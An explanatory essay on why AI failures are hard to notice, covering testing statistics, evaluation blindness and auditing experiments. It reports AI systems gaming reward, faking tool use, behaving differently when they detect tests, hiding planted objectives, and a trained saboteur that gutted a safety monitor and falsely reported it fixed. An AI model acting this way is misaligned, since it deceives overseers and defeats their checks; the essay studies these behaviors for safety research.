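# AI failures that are easy to fix once noticed but hard to notice

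## What it means to notice a failure, and to fix it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system goes wrong, the hard part is more often noticing the failure than fixing it. If this is true, it affects whether developers, regulators and outside researchers should spend money on finding faults or on getting better at fixing known ones.

A failure here is behavior by an AI system that its developer, or the people it affects, would reject if they saw it. For example, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, or a hiring tool might mark down applicants from one part of town. Such failures can happen without a crash or an error message, and many are silent, meaning that they trigger no alarm and change no metric that anyone monitors.

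### Five dates

To test the claim, one has to put dates on a failure. Five will do:

1. **Entry**: the fault gets into the system.
2. **Noticing** (or detection): someone, anyone at all, first recognises that the failure is happening.
3. **Acknowledgement**: someone able to repair it accepts that it is real.
4. **Diagnosis**: someone finds the cause.
5. **Repair**: a change removes the failure, and someone checks that it has gone.

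A person can be affected by a failure without noticing it. An applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly turns down sees just a rejection letter, and recognising a pattern requires comparing many applications. A failure is repaired only when the system stops producing it. If the company blocks the one invented refund policy that customers complained about, and the chatbot goes on inventing others, the company has hidden a symptom without repairing the failure. Engineers can also repair a failure before they know its cause, often by returning the system to an earlier version, which is called a rollback.

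Companies that run large online services already keep records along these lines. They typically divide an incident into four stages: detection, triage (deciding how serious the problem is and which team should handle it), diagnosis and mitigation. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) sets out these stages in a study of Microsoft's cloud services, and *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for software that investigates incidents, uses the same four. The scheme is a good model, but timing starts only when someone or something raises an alert. It has no separate stage for the time a fault spent in the system before the alert, and that gap matters a great deal here.

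### What counts as a bottleneck

Noticing a failure is the bottleneck when two conditions hold. First, most of the harm happens before anyone has seen the failure, or at least before anyone able to fix it has accepted that it exists. Second, effort spent looking for the failure would have prevented more harm than the same effort spent fixing it.

In a hypothetical case, a fault affects a different 1,000 people every day. Somebody first sees it on day 20, the company acknowledges it on day 30, engineers find the cause on day 33, and the repair is in place on day 34.

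| Wait | Days | People affected | People spared by halving the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to noticing | 20 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticing to acknowledgement | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Acknowledgement to diagnosis | 3 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Diagnosis to repair | 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

Of the 34,000 people affected, 59% encountered the fault before anyone had noticed it, and 88% before the company had acknowledged it. Halving the repair time would have spared 500 people, compared with 10,000 for halving the time it took someone to notice the fault. Even fixing the fault the moment the company acknowledged it would have spared only 4,000.

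Cutting a day from either wait ends the failure a day sooner and spares 1,000 people. The wait for noticing matters more in this example only because it lasts twenty days, while the repair takes one. This is why the second condition, about effort, is needed. Halving the first wait does twenty times as much good as halving the second, so it is the better use of money unless it costs more than twenty times as much. If finding the fault sooner would have taken a department of full-time testers, and one more engineer would have halved the repair time, the money might be better spent on the engineer, even though most of the harm came before the fault was noticed.

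Noticing a fault early also lets people switch the feature off or warn users while engineers are still looking for the cause. This advantage is not included in the arithmetic.

The effort condition is hard to check against real cases because they can't be rerun, but an experiment can be. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) replayed deployments of programs that AI agents had written. They changed the alarm that called the agent back in one replay and the skill of the repair in another. A better alarm recovered far more of the lost work than flawless repair with the old alarm. The better alarm gained little with two weaker models, whose repairs seldom worked, so the test can come out either way.

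Real records are also incomplete. A failure that nobody has noticed has no dates, so any collection of dated failures omits the cases that would most strongly support the claim. It usually also omits faults that a routine check caught within the hour, which would count against the claim.

### Three obstacles

"It took them a month to fix" can describe three quite different situations.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures by how they come to light: some trigger an alert within minutes, some surface within hours or days, and silent ones are found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. Of the 36 public incidents Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. The sample is small, and it comes from court documents, regulatory filings and published accounts of breakdowns, which probably overrepresent failures that ran long enough to hurt somebody.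 The silent share of all failures could well be lower. Often nobody notices a failure because nothing is monitoring for it. Ganatra and colleagues examined cases in which Microsoft's automatic monitors had missed the early signs of trouble, and found that in more than 40% of them no relevant monitor existed.

In another case, someone notices the failure but their report is overlooked. For example, a user writes in to say that the assistant has got worse, and the message joins several hundred others, most of which don't describe a specific problem. It helps to have a way of telling the real reports from the rest, and a person with the authority to act on them. More testing helps less, since it adds another report to be sorted.

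In the last case, the company has acknowledged the failure, but its engineers cannot find the cause. The fault may appear only under rare conditions, or several changes may have been released in the same week. The remedy is better records of what the system did and a way to reproduce the fault on demand.

One fault can involve more than one of these. For example, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug that made the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, lose track of its own reasoning was released on March 26, 2026, took more than a week to trace, and was fixed on April 10.

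The obstacles also differ in how well they support the claim. A failure that nobody saw supports it directly. A failure that users reported without effect supports it only on the looser reading, in which a failure counts as noticed only once the people who can act on it have understood it. A failure that everyone acknowledges but nobody can explain counts against the claim, as does one whose cause the developer knows but leaves in place.

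### An older version from open-source software

Programmers were arguing about this long before chatbots. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), Eric Raymond tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers were writing over the internet under Linus Torvalds, had so few bugs. Torvalds released new versions constantly, in the early days sometimes more than once a day, and treated his users as fellow developers. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond concluded that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He shortened this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's Law.

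Raymond first wrote that every problem would be "transparent to somebody". Torvalds partly disagreed, replying that the person who understands and fixes a problem is often not the one who first identifies it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond thought the correction important, but held that with enough people looking, both finding and fixing tend to happen quickly.

Torvalds was comparing finding a problem with understanding it, which is closer to comparing noticing with diagnosis than noticing with repair. He gave this as an opinion based on experience, without figures. Raymond's own evidence was that undiscovered bugs had not made Linux collapse. That evidence is weak, because a system can run well for years with a serious flaw in it. The software engineer Robert Glass later called Linus's Law a fallacy because it lacked support.

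The Heartbleed bug shows how much the two men's positions differ. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts internet traffic. The faulty code was released in March 2012, and anyone could have read it, but researchers didn't find the flaw until the beginning of April 2014. They then needed only six days to get a patch out. The long delay before discovery and the quick repair fit Torvalds's remark, but they fit badly with the idea that enough people read open code to catch its bugs.

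AI has since made it much easier to look for flaws. People who use language models to search open-source software for security holes report finding them wherever they look, according to Open Source Security's *given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow* (2026). The holes were already there, but nobody had looked. The open-source maintainer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that the bottleneck in software security is now working out which of the reported flaws are real. In May 2026 Torvalds himself called the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because so many people were sending in the same AI-found bugs. The blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* puts the volume at two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026. In terms of the five dates, the long wait in software security may now be between noticing and acknowledgement.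 Torvalds's original remark dates from a time when looking for flaws took far more effort, and the claim about AI systems may also hold only for a time.

### How a model is made, tested and released

Faults can enter an AI system at several points, and how easy they are to notice and fix depends a lot on where they enter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages.

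Developers first collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model learns general patterns from that data and stores them as numerical weights. Post-training then makes the raw model usable. Developers show it examples of good answers, or they score its outputs and use that score, called the reward signal, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Many current models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer.

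Developers then put the model into a larger system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that puts a chat window, content filters and web access around several models. Developers next release the system, then monitor and update it for as long as the product lasts. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post about OpenAI's account of one bad update, noted that the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT had gone through five major updates since its launch. Each update gave users a different model under the same product name. Every such change can cause a regression, a loss of quality in something that used to work.

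A fault in the written instructions that a company gives its model may take only minutes to fix by deleting a line. A bad habit from post-training may require a rollback or another round of training. A fault from pre-training can cost far more to fix, though developers can sometimes train over it later. A fault that enters during training may also be in the model for months before release, and if someone notices it in that time, it can be fixed before any user encounters it.

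Most organised searching for failures therefore happens before release, mainly through evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes testing snapshots of the model from various points in training, including a version without any safeguards. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar routine for ChatGPT updates, which starts with evaluations on stored sets of questions, followed by spot checks and testing by experts who use the model directly. OpenAI treats the evaluation scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to its users.

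Several other practices are meant to catch failures that evaluations miss. In an audit, someone, often an outsider, systematically examines a system for one stated kind of failure. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw that meets set rules. An incident database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A post-mortem is a developer's published account of what went wrong, when and why, and how the developer fixed it. Microsoft's internal version, as Ganatra and colleagues describe it, includes a set of "why" questions, among them why detection took so long.

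Audits and red teams can help people notice a failure sooner. Bounties can too, and they give the finder somebody to tell. Databases and post-mortems come afterwards and supply most of the dates that people outside a company see. All of these would matter less if testing before release were dependable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance on those tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be once people are using it.

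## Why tests and averages miss failures

A careful test can still miss a failure that is too rare to turn up, too slight to distinguish from chance, or confined to so few users that it barely changes the average. In these cases, testers can calculate how much testing would be enough. Such calculations help less when the test measures the wrong thing, and people disagree about whether more testing can solve that problem.

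### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot has probability p of giving a certain kind of bad answer, and its developer tests it n times. If each test is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no bad answer is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in one reply out of 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests won't reveal it. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, the same failure would occur more than 25,000 times a day.

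The same formula shows that a clean result proves little. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 95% confidence, 10,000 clean tests rule out only failure rates above 3 in 10,000. A failure just under that limit could still happen about 750,000 times a day at ChatGPT's volume. Bajaj proposes that AI systems used for decisions such as credit or medical triage should be allowed at most one failure per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. Showing that a system meets even this standard would take about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure.

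All of this assumes that the test questions resemble what users really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make testing more realistic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and counted the known kinds. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

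Even testing on this scale misses rare failures. The team estimated that it could expect to detect a new misbehavior only if its rate was at least about 3 in 100,000. It also acknowledged that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is again about 90%.

How closely a test resembles real use matters as much as how many conversations it includes. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a habit Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They found in hindsight that their simulation method would have revealed the habit before release. For the later GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the true rate was 35.2. The team puts most of the error down to differences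 between the simulated environment and the real one. A sample of 10,000 conversations would have about a 3% chance of containing no calculator hacking at the true rate, but about an 84% chance at the simulated rate.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The rule of three works for a failure that the tester can name. Developers also want to know how likely the next conversation is to contain a kind of failure that nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for estimating this in 1953, based on wartime codebreaking work he had done with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

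The Good-Turing estimate is simple:

chance that the next conversation shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / n

If a tester reads 10,000 conversations and sees 20 kinds of failure exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. Kinds seen more than once don't count toward the 20. Many one-offs suggest that more kinds remain unseen, while a tester who keeps seeing the same few failures has probably found most of the common ones.

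The guarantee on the estimate's error is loose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound for n conversations: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, the bound is about five percentage points, or 25 times the estimate in the example. The bound has to cover the worst case, and the typical error is much smaller.

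A single example of a situation is also a weak reason to trust a system in it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore sets a minimum number of examples for each situation and estimates how much of real use involves situations with fewer than the minimum.

Developers seldom fix the number of tests in advance. They test for a while, look at the results and decide whether to continue, which gives them many chances to stop when the tests have, by luck, found few failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a stopping rule that remains valid however often developers check the results.

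The method uses an imaginary gambler who repeatedly bets that the next session will not show a new kind of failure. The odds make the bet fair if the chance of a new kind is exactly 10%, and a losing one on average if the chance is higher. In either case, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying the starting money by twenty. So if the money does grow twentyfold, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind has dropped below 10%, and stop testing.

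Li and colleagues tried this on records of real programming sessions with AI agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. At first, about 15% of sessions contained a failure, and every kind was new. They needed an average of 3,045 labelled sessions to certify that the chance of meeting a new kind was below 10%. When an automated judge did part of the labelling, the number of careful labels needed fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

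That much work gives only modest assurance, because almost one session in ten could still contain a previously unseen failure. The method also counts every failure equally. Li and colleagues point out that if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures.

### Forecasting rare behavior from near misses

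Testers can learn more from each question by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's answers to the same question vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the bad behavior the query's "elicitation probability". They estimate it by asking the same question many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

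The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of those n queries.

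The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics first used to study events such as floods. The theory predicts how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets larger.

Jones and colleagues mostly tested requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a developer feel safe. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

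These results come from Claude models released in 2024, and the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. The method also assumes that queries after release are like the ones in the test, but people trying to misuse a model change their wording until something works.

Two later papers build on this idea. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed some danger threshold. This chance is 1 − Fⁿ, where F is the share of queries below the threshold. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries closely matched the results for the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the model so that forecasts of its worst behavior become more accurate.

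The main limit of forecasting as a way to notice failures is that somebody has to name the behavior first. Jones and colleagues could forecast recipes for chlorine gas because they knew to look for them. Nobody could have used the method to forecast calculator hacking before someone had thought of it. The Good-Turing estimate does cover failures nobody has thought of, but it doesn't identify them.

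### Small declines and luck

Some failures are common but slight. Suppose an update lowers an assistant's accuracy from 70% to 67%. Millions of users get worse answers, but on a modest-sized test the drop is hard to distinguish from chance.

If each version answers its own random set of questions, the number of questions needed per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

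Here p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' true success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real difference. Rates of 70% and 67% require about 3,800 questions per version. A developer with only 1,000 per version has roughly a 30% chance of catching the drop. Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many questions.

Pairing, which means giving both versions the same questions, can reduce this a good deal. With separate sets, one version may do worse just because it happened to get harder questions. With a shared set, only the questions on which the two versions disagree tell them apart. If d is the share of such questions, the number needed is about:

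n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the versions disagree on 10% of questions, about 860 questions are enough, and if they disagree on 20%, about 1,700 are. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of questions needed if the versions' answers are no more alike than chance would make them, but it normally helps because an update usually changes only part of a model's behavior.

Developers also watch many measures at once. With 100 measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, chance alone will produce about five false alarms per update, and staff soon learn to ignore the alarms. To keep false alarms rare across all 100, developers have to set a stricter threshold on each, which raises the number of questions the unpaired test needs from 3,800 to about 9,000 per version.

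Rates of misbehavior also vary while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that they often varied more during the life of one model than they changed when the next model replaced it. Changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions during that time may explain part of this variation. Even so, someone watching a chart of these rates would have trouble telling a moderate regression from ordinary variation.

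### What an average hides

An overall error rate is the average of each group's error rate, weighted by the group's share of users. Suppose 5% of users get errors 35% of the time and everyone else gets them 1% of the time, a gap similar to one auditors have found in commercial face-analysis software. The overall rate is 0.05 × 35% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.7%. That may look acceptable, even though the small group gets nearly two-thirds of the errors.

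The average can even improve while a serious failure begins. In this invented example, an update helps most users and badly harms a few:

| | Share of users | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5% | 3% | 35% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 3% | 1% |
| Overall | 100% | 3% | 2.7% |

A developer who looks only at the bottom row will report progress.

More data would not fix this, because the average would still be 2.7% however precisely it was measured. Calculating the error rate separately for each group would reveal the problem. In a test with 1,000 users, about 50 would belong to the small group, and 17 or 18 of them would get an error, compared with one or none at a 1% error rate. Bajaj therefore recommends that developers calculate results for separate groups alongside the overall figure.

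It is hard to know which groups to separate. A company may not record its users' first language or skin tone, and it can't try every combination of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits already produce 1,024 groups, more than the number of users in the test. The groups can also be kinds of task. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that programming makes up a relatively small share of use, so a fault that ruined only programming answers would barely change an average across all conversations.

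### Measuring the wrong thing

A measurement can be precise and broken down by every relevant group, yet still miss a failure because it measures something else. Bajaj calls this evaluation blindness. A measure is blind to a kind of failure if its readings during the failure stay within a set tolerance of normal and no other measure in use reveals the problem. The failure will never set off an alarm as long as the set of measures stays the same.

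Bajaj divides such cases into incidental and structural blindness. Blindness is incidental when a check could have revealed the failure but nobody had installed it. For example, a company might never have set up a filter that searches a chatbot's replies for personal data. Blindness is structural when no signal available from the system could have revealed the failure, so people need different evidence, such as careful human judgments of the answers.

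The distinction matters for the claim that noticing failures is the main obstacle, because if most silent failures are incidental, a known and often easy check would have caught them. Bajaj sorts public incidents into six classes and judges that this is true of most failures in three of them.

That distinction depends on what counts as available, though. One of her structural examples is a programming error in a widely used library for training language models. Every measure taken during training looked normal, and no training chart could have shown the error. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification, both of which were available to anyone.

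A measure can also go wrong because the system behaves differently when somebody is testing it. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's behavior to a second copy of the model and asked it to tell tests from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. Often the format made a test recognizable, for instance because the questions looked like an exam. In tests of whether the model would deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. The rates for replies that the team generated from real conversations were much closer to those in real use.

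Good test results can be hard to interpret. Suppose developers find a model deceiving users, train against it, and then find fewer deceptions. The model may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deceiving, or learned to deceive only where nobody is likely to check. All three would produce the same test score. Good behavior under supervision is also weak evidence about how a system would act if it had real power and nobody could switch it off, and nobody can safely test that. If a system were far more capable than people, testers might not understand what they observed.

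Earlier AI systems were also too limited to show the behavior that worried people, so there was little to study. OpenAI now counts cases of misbehavior in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, including deceiving users about tool use.

### Whether fixing visible problems leaves the hidden ones

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong, and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that this would probably work for AI too, as long as people could see the problems. So if AI does cause a catastrophe, he argues, the cause will probably be something this process did not catch, and he thinks safety research should concentrate on such cases.

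Problems can go unnoticed and unfixed when people are rewarded for reducing the number that are visible. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on the company dashboard. The programmers can earn it by fixing faults or by removing the messages. The dashboard shows fewer errors either way, but over time more of the software fails silently.

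He argues that training on human ratings has the same flaw. Raters mark down the bad behavior they notice, and training makes that behavior less common, but it doesn't discourage bad behavior that looks good to them. This selection is enough to produce misleading behavior, even without any intention to deceive.

This argument contains a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that the faults left after training will mostly be hard to see, which follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 faults, raters can see 80 of them, and training removes 90% of those. Eight visible faults and 20 hidden ones remain. The model is better than it was, but the hidden share of its faults has risen from 20% to 71%. The stronger claim is that training turns visible faults into hidden ones, as the bonus did with the error messages. If that happened to 30 of the 80 visible faults, the model would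 end up with 50 hidden faults and might be more dangerous than before. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens, and how often.

The numbers in this example don't come from any theory. The formulas above are limited in a similar way, because they give the chance that a certain test will miss a failure of a certain size, but not how many such failures exist. An AI system could have thousands of one-in-a-million faults or none, and a few thousand clean tests would look the same.

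Wentworth's other cases concern questions that nobody thinks to ask. Someone might get an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, find that it works perfectly, and never ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory test would have had to be huge and last for decades to reveal how the lead harmed people.

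Wentworth's division between situations where trial and error works and those where it fails is too sharp, however. Trial and error can work late, or only for some faults, and one check may catch a problem that another missed. Leaded gasoline did immense harm for a long time, but people eventually discovered the harm and acted on it. A failure's seriousness depends on how much damage it does before someone notices it, and whether anyone can still fix it then. Most of today's AI failures can still be fixed at that point, but Wentworth is mainly concerned with those that would be noticed too late.

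*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) is a reply to Wentworth by a researcher whose proposal he had challenged. The proposal is to train an AI system to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, and then to improve it step by step under close supervision. The post agrees that this would probably fail and mainly disputes Wentworth's certainty. It gives rough chances of failure of 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and hidden problems, and 70% from confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of getting past all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The researcher offers the three percentages as guesses, thinking out loud.

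The disagreement is about how much indirect evidence is worth. A critical comment beneath the post points out that training can reward a model for text that sounds like an honest search of its own thinking, but can't directly reward the search, and that faking the search may be easier. The post's author replies by comparing the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see whether a student understands, but can set harder questions, leave the room, and ask for an essay explaining the principles. Each test the student passes is some evidence of understanding, though none is proof.

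One commenter rejects this reasoning, arguing that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and may not even update their beliefs in the right direction.

The post also raises the question of whether other fields make progress despite equally stubborn problems. One reply in the comments is that they mostly don't, except where something lets them avoid the difficulty, such as a market in which enough customers can recognise a bad product. By that standard, a programming assistant that has become worse is a favorable case, because its users can tell. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects people is a much harder case, because the employer who pays for it never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

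## Experiments that separate finding a flaw from fixing it

Real failures can't be rerun, so researchers also study noticing and repair separately in the laboratory. They can plant a flaw in a model and see whether testers who know nothing about it can find it. Or they can name a flaw, supply a way to measure it, and see how much of it someone can remove.

### Hunting for a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to work out what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to reward hack, which means exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing what people want, and to keep this objective secret. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

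That result is respectable, but it comes from only four attempts at one flaw. The game is also hard to repeat with people, since an auditor who has learned the answer can't play again. Researchers at Anthropic therefore gave the job to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which turn parts of a model's internal activity into something people can read. A single investigator won the Marks game 13% of the time and tended to stick with an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

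The same researchers built another agent for an easier job. They told it which behavior to look for, and it had to write a test that could distinguish models with the behavior from models without it. It succeeded in 88% of runs, and a few subtle or rare behaviors accounted for most of its failures. The gap between 42% and 88% suggests that much of the difficulty lies in knowing what to look for, but it doesn't establish this, because the two agents had different tasks and worked on different models.

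Bricken and colleagues also tried an agent with no target, which held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviors, along with many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to read.

To find out which tools help, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some flattered every user. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, or subtly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team instilled each behavior in two ways, with either example conversations or documents describing the behavior, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its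 behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw-text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of the same three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
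| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant. Raw-text completion drops the chat format, sampling gets the model to write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. None of them improved the results when the investigator worked unaided, partly because it often didn't use them. It never tried raw-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The tools did improve the results once a helper model was generating a large and varied set of prompts.

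Access to a model's internals helped less in AuditBench than in the Marks game, where Bricken and colleagues had found interpretability tools and searching the training data key to winning. In AuditBench, tools that work on the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

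How the model was trained made a bigger difference. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time when the model had learned its behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession. When it had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, they succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles one with a natural flaw, so the experiment doesn't give a general detection rate.

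### Evidence that nobody recognises

Some investigators saw evidence of a flaw and still missed it. One model had a planted tendency to become drastically more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but the investigators classified it as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. An interpretability tool found activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

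Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found the same problem when they tested Anthropic's audits. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, without training them to conceal it. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for and reported that the monitor was fixed.

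An automated agent then produced about 2,100 test conversations with the three saboteurs and two harmless models. A human researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but the flags disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. Many of the other conversations contained milder misbehavior, which raised the averages for the harmless models too. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the averages alone would have revealed all three saboteurs if the models had shown as little background misbehavior as a released Claude model.

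In that experiment, most of the search was already done before the human researcher started. The researcher only had to read the highest-scoring conversations, which took less than an afternoon. Some of the difficulty of noticing flaws may therefore take little effort to remove, at least for flaws that the model does not hide.

### Repairing a flaw that already has a name

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) started with ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts, and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each failure came with three to five public benchmarks and a small open model to repair, with two to seven billion parameters.

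Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A separate monitor checked the code against the rules, which forbade copying the behavior of a stronger model or using any benchmark data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and an evaluator scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and code. They continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

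The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

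The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 79% for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. They closed only 39% for concealing uncertainty and 26% for sycophancy. So some failures remained mostly unrepaired even after they had been named, measured and given two days of sustained work. Sycophancy in particular is a poor example of a failure that is easy to fix once noticed.

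Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, to check whether the agents had only trained away the symptoms in the other benchmarks. The top-scoring method improved the model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements also carried over when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in Petri's tests, which used open-ended conversations of one, three and five turns. However, when the agents could work on only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise. A repair seems to need several independent measures of the failure, so someone must already have examined it in several ways.

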